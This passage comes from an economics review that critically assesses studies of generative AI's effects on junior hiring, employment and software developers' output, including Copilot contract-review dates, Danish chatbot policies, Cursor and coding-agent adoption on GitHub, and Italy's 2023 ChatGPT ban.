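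Hosseini and Lichtinger have the opposite problem, because junior employment at adopters was already falling before those firms first advertised for an AI integrator. They suggest that some firms had started using AI and cutting junior jobs before they advertised. Leaving out the information sector, where early use was most likely, largely removes the earlier decline and hardly changes the later one. But technology companies had hired heavily after the pandemic and then cut back, so leaving out the sector also removes much of that cycle.

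Another reason for doubt is that junior employment turned down in early 2023, when only roughly 5% of the eventual adopters had posted their first integrator advertisement. Before 2023, about 30 firms a month were posting their first. The researchers suggest that the other firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work. That would still be an effect of AI, but it would come from firms' expectations rather than their use of it.

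Their figures on hiring are less convincing than those on employment. They estimate that after early 2023, adopters' quarterly hiring of juniors fell by 5.0 relative to other firms'. But adopters had been hiring about 30 people a quarter, and other firms 6. If higher interest rates had cut hiring by a fifth everywhere, adopters would have lost 6 hires and other firms 1.2, a gap of 4.8 even if AI had no effect.

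Different start dates could also reverse the sign of the estimated effect for a single firm. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees when it first pays for AI, 112 a year later when it advertises for an integrator, and 104 a year after that, while other firms stay at 100. Junior employment has then grown by 4% since the first payment but fallen by 7% since the advertisement. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Ramp's estimates for high-intensity adopters keep rising for two years after the first payment.

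The choice of comparison group matters less. When Kharazian and colleagues compare adopters with never-adopters, the estimated gain in entry-level jobs at high-intensity firms falls only from 12.0% to 11.5%. For low-intensity firms, the estimated change in total headcount goes from −0.6% to +6.5%, but these firms were already growing faster than never-adopters in every month tested before adoption.

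Workers moving between firms could exaggerate either result. Suppose non-adopters in the résumé data hired every junior whom adopters turned away. Adopters have 17.3% of employment, so if both groups had the same share of juniors, a 6.6% fall at adopters would raise junior employment elsewhere by 1.4%. The comparison would show the full 8%, even though no junior jobs had disappeared overall. In the Ramp data, a 10% gain at the high-intensity firms is about 4,500 workers. Probably few of them came from the comparison firms, because adopters can recruit from the whole country. But most probably left another employer, so the gain does not measure new jobs.

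Both studies use Revelio's data, so researchers with access to all the sources could test some of these explanations by finding the firms that appear in both and following their junior employment from the first payment and from the first advertisement. Timing would be the main explanation if the change in junior employment switched sign depending on the date used; otherwise, the difference between the types of firms would matter more. Showing that AI caused the change would still require start dates unrelated to a firm's growth, for instance from a vendor that offers free access to small firms in a random order.

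### Adoption dates from contract reviews

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found such dates for 5,414 large multinational companies that already used GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and reviewing code. These companies have scheduled contract reviews with GitHub. The reviews bring together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve new software, so buying GitHub Copilot is easier at that time. The study used the review dates on record in December 2022, a month before the business version of Copilot went on sale. A year after its review, a company was 19 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than companies still waiting for their reviews.

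They also analyzed the same companies in two conventional ways. The table shows estimated changes for technical staff, such as software and data engineers.

| Comparison | Hiring | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each company bought Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Eventual adopters and non-adopters, before and after ChatGPT's release | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Companies with earlier and later reviews, one year after a review | −7.6% | −1.6% |

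A researcher using either conventional comparison could conclude that AI destroys jobs if they measured hiring, or creates them if they measured headcount. Companies that later bought Copilot had hired unusually many people in 2021 and cut hiring sharply in 2022. Their later hiring looks low compared with that boom, but their headcount looks high because most of the people they had hired stayed. Both patterns began before Copilot was available to businesses.

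The estimates from review dates are more credible but imprecise. The estimated effect of having had a review is a 7.6% fall in hiring, with a standard error of about 4 points. To estimate the effect of Copilot itself, Raymond and Dillon divide the effect of a review by the increase in adoption. This gives a 29% fall in quarterly hiring at companies that bought Copilot because of their review, with a confidence interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. For headcount, the same calculation gives a fall of about 8%, with a confidence interval that extends almost to a 10% rise. The study therefore cannot rule out growth in technical staff nearly as large as Ramp's estimate for total headcount.

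The evidence on who lost opportunities is stronger. After a review, junior hiring fell by about 16% more in the four occupations with the most coding than in the four with the least, a highly significant difference. Hiring of experienced staff did not follow this pattern. Adopting Copilot is estimated to have reduced hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%. The companies did not lay off more people. These results support Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that adopters mainly cut junior hiring, at least for coding jobs at large firms.

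The method fails if contract reviews affect hiring in some other way, for example because companies set budgets at the same time. The researchers tested this with reviews from before Copilot's launch and found no effect on technical hiring. But they could follow those reviews for only two quarters, and the fall in hiring after Copilot's launch appeared mainly in the third and fourth quarters after a review. Hiring of accountants did not fall after reviews, which is a more useful check because it makes a general hiring freeze less likely. Engineers turned away by companies with early reviews may also have joined companies still awaiting theirs, which would exaggerate the effect. Dillon, one of the researchers, works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

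Between 2022 and 2024, quarterly technical hiring at these companies fell by 29%. Raymond and Dillon calculate that Copilot accounts for 10% of this decline if they count only the effect of having had a review, and 51% if they assume every adopter responded like the companies that bought Copilot because of a review. Even then, about half the decline would be due to other causes, such as interest rates and the end of the hiring boom.

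None of these figures measures productivity. The researchers write the number of workers a firm needs in a given job as

L = mT / a,

where T is the firm's total volume of software tasks, m is the share of tasks assigned to that job, and a is the number of tasks each worker completes. A team that handles 1,000 tasks at 10 per person needs 100 people. If AI raises output to 12.5 tasks per person, the team needs 80. If cheaper software then leads the firm to order 1,250 tasks, it needs 100 again. Employment at an adopter can therefore stay the same because AI did nothing or because demand grew as fast as productivity.

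### Danish employers' chatbot policies

For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 about their use of AI, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots can help with, including software development, accounting, journalism and teaching. About 43% of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 21% allowed it and 6% banned it.

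The study compares chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that do not, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. All comparisons are within the same occupation. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users at other workplaces, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT. After adjusting for earlier differences, the study finds effects on earnings and hours close to zero, and rules out average effects larger than 2% in the two years after the release. The same bound applies to total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Even people who used chatbots daily, or said that chatbots saved them over an hour a day, had no measurable change in earnings.

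Employers' policies help isolate the effect of chatbot use because a worker's own decision to use a chatbot may depend on ambition or career prospects. The policies also vary a lot among similar firms. Within an occupation, firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded characteristics explain only 1.3% of the variation in whether employers encourage chatbot use. The estimated effect on earnings is still close to zero when it is based only on the variation in chatbot use that comes from employers' policies.

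Encouragement is a fairly weak treatment, however. At workplaces that took no initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged use without providing training or their own chatbot, the shares were 76% and 18%. If encouragement matters only because it gets more people to use chatbots, an effect of 2% on a workplace's hours corresponds to 2/0.35, or about 6%, among the additional users. If only daily use matters, it corresponds to 2/0.11, or about 18%, among the additional daily users. The data are therefore less informative about how heavy use changes a workplace's demand for labor than about how encouragement does.

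The study also isn't a true staggered rollout, because the survey does not record when each person or employer started. The researchers instead treat everyone as starting with ChatGPT's release. An employer that began encouraging chatbots in mid-2024 counts as having done so for two years, which could hide a recent effect. The survey covered only people working in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so the comparison of users with non-users leaves out anyone who had already lost a job and left the field. To address this, Humlum and Vestergaard separately followed everyone employed at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. These workers' hours also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not.

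Workers said that chatbots had changed their work. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces with active AI policies, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written with AI. If workers use the saved time productively, output could rise without any change in pay or hours. The study does not measure output, so it does not show how chatbots affected firms' productivity.

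### Could both groups have changed together?

If AI had reduced hours by 5% at every Danish workplace, the comparison would still give an estimate of zero. This is the missing intercept problem again, and Humlum and Vestergaard look for such a shared effect in several ways.

Workers who did not use AI fared no differently at workplaces that encouraged it than at other workplaces, so there is no sign of spillovers between colleagues. The combined share of the 11 occupations in all hours and earnings in Denmark also stayed at about 20%. If AI had cut hours in these occupations by 5% and nowhere else, their share of hours would have fallen to about 19.2%. A drop of that size should be visible, although growing demand for software or accounting could have offset it.

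When asked directly, 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Workers would probably notice a pay cut that their employer attributed to AI, but they cannot know about a job that a firm decided not to advertise.

Their last argument uses an economic model in which adopters affect other firms only if the adopters' own output or employment changes. The estimated effects on adopters are close to zero, so the model implies that the effects on everyone else are also close to zero. But the model assumes that firms pay workers the full value of what they add, so unchanged pay means unchanged productivity. If employers keep the gains, they could cut prices and take business from rivals while wages stay the same. The model also leaves out foreign competitors that use AI, and firms that stop hiring because they expect to need fewer people later.

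Together, these checks make it unlikely that AI had a large shared effect on Danish pay or hours by the end of 2024. They are weaker evidence against a small effect or a general reluctance to hire beginners.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Some researchers avoid the problem of dating adoption by comparing occupations according to how much of their work AI can do. Software development is highly exposed, and roofing is not. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses the payroll records of millions of American workers, which its August 2026 revision extends through June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, and it has widened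 steadily since the first version of the study in August 2025. The researchers find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

Unlike comparisons between adopters and other firms, this design accounts for people who use AI without their employer's knowledge and firms that cut hiring because they expect AI to improve. It can also detect harm to firms that lose business to adopters. But every worker in an exposed occupation counts as treated from the same date, so the design cannot separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that affected those occupations after 2022.

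The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations or adjust for exposure to rising interest rates. But it shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. They describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused. A study by Iscenko and Millet, cited in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), raises further doubt because it found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release.

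The 19% is a gap between two groups of workers, so we can't tell from it how many jobs disappeared. If exposed and less exposed occupations each start with 100,000 young workers, three very different outcomes produce the same gap.

| What happens | Exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | Change in total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs disappear | 81,000 | 100,000 | −19,000 |
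| Workers move to less exposed jobs | 89,500 | 110,500 | 0 |
| Only less exposed jobs grow | 100,000 | 123,500 | +23,500 |

When workers move between the groups, each person counts twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other. In the example, 10,500 people change occupation and nobody is out of work, yet the gap is 19%. The finding of no economy-wide displacement is therefore compatible with a large gap. A young programmer who has to take a less suitable job may still be worse off, but would not be included in a count of lost jobs.

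*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) found a relative decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs in two public American sources, but substantial job losses in only one. It compared the employment gap between exposed and other jobs among young workers with the same gap among older ones. In a household survey that runs to September 2026, the relative decline is about 12%, although the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed. That estimate shrinks to 2% when each combination of state, occupation and month counts equally. In employers' records through 2025, which classify industries instead of occupations, the relative decline is about 16%. In those records, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by about 13% in exposed industries and rose by about 9% in others.

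Meng and Chen also applied the same classification of industries to earlier downturns. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI, young workers in the industries now considered exposed suffered relative declines of 15–18%. Industries that rely on office work may simply cut junior hiring more than others when business is weak. One difference is that employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in the earlier downturns but appears to have held up this time.

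Researchers can learn more by checking whether the decline is larger at employers that adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard did this in Denmark, where the share of early-career workers in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the share fell no more than at other workplaces, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an extra decline of more than 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, their policies can account for at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of the total decline. The rest could come from a weaker economy or from employers of both kinds hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to replace them.

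## Adoption by software projects and developers

AI adoption is often easier to date in public software projects than in firms. GitHub saves every commit, or labeled batch of changes to a project's code, with its author and time. Researchers can also measure output every week, starting years before AI tools existed, and choose comparison projects from hundreds of thousands of candidates. But these records cover only public work.

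### Cursor in 806 projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studies Cursor, a code editor whose AI can change many files at once. It dates adoption from the first commit that touches a Cursor configuration file. The researchers found such files in 3,306 repositories, the folders in which projects keep their code. They kept the 806 that at least ten users had bookmarked, which removed most toy projects. Most of the 806 adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

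To find comparison projects, the researchers estimated each repository's probability of adopting Cursor from its age and its activity over the previous months. They then matched adopters to 1,380 repositories with similar probabilities, the same main programming language and no visible use of Cursor. The groups still differed substantially. By the time they adopted Cursor, the adopters had an average of 10,103 recorded events, such as pull requests and comments, compared with 2,443 for the comparison projects. The adopters were also about six months younger.

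With the imputation estimator, commits were 55.4% above the level predicted without Cursor in the first month and 14.5% above it in the second. Lines of code added were 281.3% and 48.4% above the predicted level. Neither measure was significantly higher in later months. Averaged over all months with Cursor, commits were only 2.6% higher. The first two months were so far above this average that later commits must have fallen below the predicted level. It would be strange for a useful tool to have this effect, but we would expect this pattern if projects adopted Cursor during a burst of work that then ended.

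He et al. also ran a program that flags possible bugs and other flaws, and another that scores how hard code is to follow. Warnings and complexity rose and stayed high, but these results depend on the estimator. The table gives average changes after adoption, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna | Traditional regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (4.4) | −0.7% (6.9) | +17.8% (4.6) |
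| Lines added | +28.6% (13.7) | +53.6% (23.6) | +82.7% (16.0) |
| Warnings | +30.3% (6.7) | −10.5% (11.2) | +18.5% (4.9) |
| Complexity | +41.6% (7.6) | −3.8% (10.9) | +26.0% (5.6) |

He and colleagues suggest that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method may miss the rise in warnings and complexity because many cohorts are small. But noise does not fully explain the difference, because the method's 95% confidence interval for complexity, about −23% to +20%, excludes the imputation estimate. The imputation estimate also adjusts for each project's current size and number of contributors, which Cursor may have changed, while Callaway and Sant'Anna's method adjusts only for their values before adoption. A further model that allows for growth in the amount of code estimates a 9% rise in complexity and no rise in warnings. Cursor may well have made code more complex, but an increase of 42% is not well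 established.

Code complexity is also unlikely to explain why the gains in output disappeared. Hao He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the gains. They think many developers lost interest in Cursor, and point out that output stayed higher in months when someone edited the Cursor instructions. But each of those months includes at least one commit, the edit itself, so they would be busier than average even if Cursor had no effect.

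### Projects that already used AI

Many comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Daniotti, Wachs et al. (2026) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code and estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. He et al. therefore describe their result as the effect of Cursor compared with common practice rather than with working without AI.

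In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied projects that adopted coding agents, which can write a whole pull request on their own. They dated adoption from the first pull request that an agent wrote. They separated the 401 projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool from the 117 that had previously used an AI editor, and compared each group with projects that had the same history of AI editor use.

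| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36.3% | +3.1% |
| Lines added | +76.6% | −6.3% |
| Warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

In projects that had not used an AI editor before, the number of lines added more than tripled in the month of adoption and was still 49% to 109% higher over the next six months. In projects that had used one, commits were 16% to 28% higher for three months and then declined. By the sixth month they were 35% below the predicted level.

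Agents may work just as well in the second group, even though its gains are small. Suppose a project completes 100 tasks a month without AI, 130 with an AI editor, and 136 with an agent, whether or not it also has the editor. Adopting an agent then raises output by 36% in a project without AI but by only 5% in one that already has the editor. Both projects end up with the same output, but the 5% measures only what the agent adds beyond the editor. Hidden AI use also shrinks the estimate. If half the comparison projects recorded as having no AI start using an editor, the comparison average rises to 115 tasks, and the gain from the agent appears to be 21 tasks instead of 36.

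Projects with an earlier AI editor also had more bookmarks, with a median of 423 against 68 for the other group. Large projects may need more time to review what an agent writes. Complexity in the group with an earlier AI editor was already rising two months before adoption.

A bigger problem is that Agarwal and colleagues kept only adopters with at least ten pull requests from agents. This excludes projects that tried an agent once and then became inactive, but keeps comparison projects that became inactive. The gains therefore look larger in both groups, so the difference between the groups is more believable than the 36% figure.

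### From lines of code to releases

Usage records can show who used an AI tool even when the code contains no trace of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub data on more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of GitHub Copilot. It compared autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, with interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents, which complete a task alone. The Copilot records give the date when a developer subscribed or first used the tool. For rival products, the researchers relied on public traces, such as configuration files for Claude Code.

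One study avoided hidden use of the tool in the comparison group by matching each adopter to a developer from one year earlier who was similarly active in the same week and had submitted a pull request on the matching date. The earlier developers could not have used the tool because it did not exist yet. The adopters also could not take work from them or teach them anything, so the comparison group was free of spillovers. But this design requires a stronger assumption about trends. If developers' activity would have grown faster in 2025 than in 2024 for reasons other than AI, the estimated effect of AI would include the difference.

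The table shows estimated changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, it counts only the agents' own contributions, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +66% | +72% |
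| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | n/a |

The cumulative effect of all three generations is about 180% for commits but only 30% for releases, which are packaged versions of the software for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work, such as review. If AI multiplies output at one stage by G and human work stays the same, their best-fitting version multiplies output at the next stage by

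[0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3).

With autocomplete, lines of code increase by a factor of 3.28. The formula then gives increases of 54% in files, 30% in commits, 19% in pull requests, 13% in projects and 9% in releases. These results are close to the figures in the table, but the researchers chose the formula's two parameters to fit those figures, so the match is only weak evidence that human review is the bottleneck.

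Part of the contrast between commits and releases may come from differences in who is in each sample. The study measures changes relative to a developer's own earlier output, so it drops people with no releases in the weeks before adoption. Only 2,800 of 17,346 Claude Code adopters remain in the estimate for releases. They may be more active developers, who generally gain less. Still, the researchers find that gains shrink similarly from code to releases at all levels of earlier activity.

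The percentages also overstate the growth in total output, because a developer with one commit a week counts as much as one with 20. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. Weighting each group by its earlier commits gives an increase of about 70% instead of 109%.

Usage records don't show why a developer started using a tool, and some may start because they are entering a busy period. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages software so that it runs on different computers). Commits jumped by 137% for GitHub Pro and 413% for Docker in the first week, then fell back quickly. After 21 to 30 weeks they were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect, and 23% higher for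 Docker, which may itself save time. The 109% gain from interactive agents is well above both of these later figures. The 36% gain from autocomplete is less secure, although it is compatible with the randomized trials of Copilot.

The timing of later gains is some further evidence that the tool caused them. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect declined at first, then rose sharply when a much better model, Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, had no such rise. A busy period at adoption would not explain a rise months later.

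App stores provide evidence on total output. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. Good apps may take longer than that to find users, and these figures have no comparison group, so they cannot isolate AI's effect. But unlike comparisons between developers, they do not count work that moves from one developer to another as new output.

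### Comparing programming languages

Developers choose when to adopt AI tools, so some researchers use differences between programming languages instead of differences in adoption date. Early Copilot worked better in languages with more public code to learn from. If nothing else changed, developers who already used those languages should have gained more when Copilot became generally available in June 2022.

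Ye (2025), in *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, applied this idea to 26,026 developers at American public companies. Ye asked ChatGPT to rate how useful AI was for each language. Python scored 1, and the statistical language Stata scored 0.5. A developer's exposure is the average score of the languages they used, weighted by how much code they wrote in each:

exposure = Σ (language's share of the developer's code × language's score).

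Someone who wrote 80% Python and 20% Stata would score 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Ye measured the shares between June 2019 and June 2021, so a developer could not change this score by switching languages after Copilot's launch.

After the launch, the most exposed quarter of developers became 1.16 percentage points more likely than the rest to contribute code to their company's projects in a given month. The effect was 1.67 points for developers who had been on GitHub longer and close to zero for the others. Ye suggests that newer developers moved toward more original projects because AI had made ordinary code a weaker signal of ability.

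These estimates do not measure the full effect of Copilot, because the comparison group could use it too. If Copilot raises each developer's output by 20% multiplied by their exposure score, developers with scores of 0.9 and 0.75 gain 18% and 15%, and difference-in-differences finds only the 3-point gap. Developers also use Python to build AI systems, which made it more popular after ChatGPT's release independently of Copilot. Even with thousands of developers, the data contain only as many independent language-wide shocks as there are languages.

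Ye also compares the same developer's work in different languages, which removes differences between people but makes switching between languages a more serious problem. Suppose a developer makes 50 commits a month in Python and 50 in Stata, then moves 5 from Stata to Python because Copilot is better at Python. The comparison would show a gain of 10 commits, although the total is still 100. Ye finds that newer developers increased their work only in languages that were new to them and well served by AI, so some switching occurred. Switching has since become more widespread. InfoQ (2026) reports that GitHub's 2025 data showed the biggest change in its language ranking in more than a decade, and argues that AI helped TypeScript because the two work well together.

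The design also loses its comparison group as AI improves in other languages. Suppose AI raises output by 20% in Python and 5% in R in one year, then by 30% and 25% in the next. The estimated advantage for Python falls from 15 percentage points to 5, although AI has become more useful in both. He and colleagues cite a study that found 17.8% more releases of Python packages than of R packages after Copilot became available. That comparison is informative about the early period, when Copilot did not yet support R well. A similar study today would mostly measure the remaining difference in AI quality between the languages.

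### Busy periods, shared developers and shared code

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) studies 5,346 developers who adopted Claude Code. In the month of adoption, the number of languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. The researchers compared early adopters with later ones and found little sign that the groups had differed on this measure beforehand. They still call the result an association, because a new project may have caused both the adoption and the new languages. For example, a developer who decides to build an app in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to install an AI agent that week.

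When Quispe and Xu leave out every commit that names Claude as a co-author, about two-thirds of the increase in languages used remains. They conclude that they are not just counting the agent's output. But this result also makes it more likely that people used more languages because they had started a new project. That would explain the increase in work without Claude at least as well as the agent does, unless people used AI there without recording it.

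The first-month jump after adopting Cursor may also reflect a large feature that the team was already planning to start, which matching on past activity cannot account for. Docker adopters, whom Demirer and colleagues also identified from a file in the code, had a large jump in activity that faded within about five weeks. A short burst after adopting Cursor is therefore poor evidence that the editor made developers faster.

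The lack of a long-run gain in projects that adopted Cursor is compatible with the doubling of commits that Demirer and colleagues find. The Cursor study covers earlier models and compares adopters with projects that could use other AI at the same time. It also follows projects rather than people. If developers use the time they save to start new projects, their total output rises while the original project's output stays the same.

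Comparing projects can also overstate the effect of AI. Suppose a developer makes 20 commits a month to each of two projects, introduces Cursor in one, and moves 5 commits there from the other. The first project's output rises by 25%, but the developer's total does not change. Tracking developers instead of projects avoids this error as long as all their projects are public. If they move work from private repositories to public ones, that work still looks like new output.

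Shared code can raise or lower the measured output of comparison projects. If AI helps volunteers improve a free payment-processing library, an online shop that uses the library may release new features sooner. It may also write fewer lines of code, because the library now handles more tasks. Comparing the shop with AI adopters would then understate AI's effect on releases and overstate its effect on lines of code. Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem on the comparison side by using the previous year's developers, but adopters may still benefit from libraries that other people improved with AI.

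There is good evidence that agents greatly increased the amount of public code their users wrote, even allowing for busy periods. It is less certain that agents caused the smaller rise in releases, since other changes between 2024 and 2025 could explain much of a 20% gain.

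## Comparisons between countries and regions

Comparing countries with different access to an AI tool avoids the bias that arises when developers choose when to install it. A programmer in Rome, for example, has no say in whether Italy blocks ChatGPT. Like other comparisons of whole markets, country comparisons also capture spillovers within each country. But there are few countries to compare, they differ in many other ways, and people get around blocks, as Chinese scientists did with ChatGPT.

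### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked access from the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, on April 28.

The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), appeared while the ban was still in force. It followed more than 8,000 professional GitHub users and estimated that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which does not find this fall. The larger study compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the four after. Its main outcome is whether a user produced any output on a given day.

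This share did not change significantly for Italian users as a whole. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, it rose by 1.9 percentage points from about 23%. Project owners also accepted more of the code changes these users proposed. Experienced users' output did not change significantly, but they closed fewer issues (bug reports or feature requests). Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that less experienced users had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, or that the chatbot had distracted them.

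These contrasts are weaker than they first appear. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, beginners' higher acceptance rate remained highly significant, but neither their rise in output nor the fall in issues closed by experienced users was significant at the 5% level. The two groups' estimated effects on output differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 1.5, so chance could explain that difference too.

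*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks and found the reverse for beginners. It measured output by counting new projects, commits and pull requests.

| | First version (2023) | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Other European countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
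| Length of ban studied | First days | Four working days | All four weeks |
| Effect on all users | −50% for two days | Not significant | −6.4% |
| Effect on less experienced users | n/a | +8% | −15.2% |

The longer period does not explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues already find a fall of about 8% in the first week. The studies may disagree because they measure different outcomes, since a developer who makes 8 commits a day instead of 12 has produced less but still counts as active. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they count actions. The studies also define beginners differently, one as the newer half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters.

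The estimated 6.4% fall also depends on the baseline. Relative to the other countries, Italian output was about 6% higher in the first two weeks of the data than in the last week before the ban. None of the differences before the ban is statistically significant, but using only the last four weeks before it as the baseline reduces the estimated fall to about 4%.

### How Italians got around the ban

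A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian search interest in VPNs on Google was 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other European Union countries, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. These figures cover all internet users, and searching for a VPN does not prove that someone used one to reach ChatGPT, but the timing suggests that many people tried to.

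If Italian developers kept using ChatGPT during the ban, the studies underestimate the effect of losing it. Bonabi and colleagues check for this by looking only at the first week, when they assume few people had a VPN, and get similar results. But searches for VPNs jumped that week. Looking for a way around the ban also takes time, which could lower output even among people who regained access the same day.

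Developers could also switch to other tools, such as GitHub Copilot, which the ban did not affect. Bonabi and colleagues find a fall of 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They conclude that few people switched, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that many did.

### What a four-week removal can show

The effect of losing a tool can differ from the effect of adopting it. Suppose a developer completed 100 tasks a month before ChatGPT and 110 with it, a gain of 10. If she has lost the habit of searching for answers herself, her output might fall to 95 during a ban, and an estimate based on the ban would overstate the gain as 15 tasks. If she has learned from using ChatGPT, her output might fall only to 106, and the estimate would understate the gain as 4.

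People can also postpone work during a short ban. Bonabi and colleagues find little sign of this, since output returned to its earlier level after the ban but did not rise above it. A more basic limit is that ChatGPT had been out for only four months. Companies had barely begun to reorganize work or change their hiring around it, so the ban cannot show the effects of those changes.

The standard errors in both studies also don't account for shocks that affect all Italians, which is a serious problem when only one country is treated. A placebo test that reassigns the ban to each country in turn can't give a p-value below 1/4 in the study with four countries, or below 1/3 in the study with three. A national holiday could cause such a country-wide shock. The fourth week of the ban included Liberation Day, which fell on a Tuesday, and many Italians may have taken the Monday off. Bonabi and colleagues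 estimate a fall of about 7% that week, after adjusting for public holidays but not for extra days of leave.

Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis for the weekend before their study period and for the week before Easter 2022, and found mostly insignificant effects. This makes an ordinary seasonal difference a less likely explanation for their result, but two placebo periods are too few to show how often Italian output changes by a few percent for other reasons.

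Comparing companies within Italy removes the effect of shocks that hit all of them equally. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that during Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT, shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed ones. Lost output during the ban cannot explain this gap, because four weeks of profit are only about 0.5% of the value of a company worth 15 times its annual profit. Investors may have expected lasting restrictions, or the more exposed industries may have had a bad month for another reason.

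The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), reports less accurate forecasts and wider gaps between the buying and selling prices of shares. These are more plausible effects of a short loss of ChatGPT, because analysts and investors use it to process information.

### Countries with and without legal access

*Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT with 27 where it did not, which avoids the problem of having a single treated country. It uses the GitHub Innovation Graph, which reports each country's activity on GitHub every quarter. The main outcome is the number of pushes, or uploads of code, per 100,000 people.

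Countries with access already had a different trend before ChatGPT, so the researchers prefer synthetic difference-in-differences. This method gives more weight to comparison countries that together had a trend similar to that of the countries with access, even if their level was different, and to the earlier quarters that best predict later ones.

Suppose pushes in countries with access rise from 100 to 120 before ChatGPT's release and to 150 after it. Over the same periods, pushes rise from 50 to 70 to 90 in comparison country A and stay at 80 in country B. Ordinary DiD uses the average gain of A and B after the release, which is 10, and estimates an effect of 30 − 10 = 20. Synthetic DiD puts all the weight on A, because pushes there rose by 20 before the release, as they did in the countries with access. It estimates an effect of 30 − 20 = 10.

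The table gives the study's estimates per 100,000 people, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Outcome | Baseline average | Ordinary DiD | Synthetic DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 741.5 | 899.3 (147.4) | 645.6 (146.4) |
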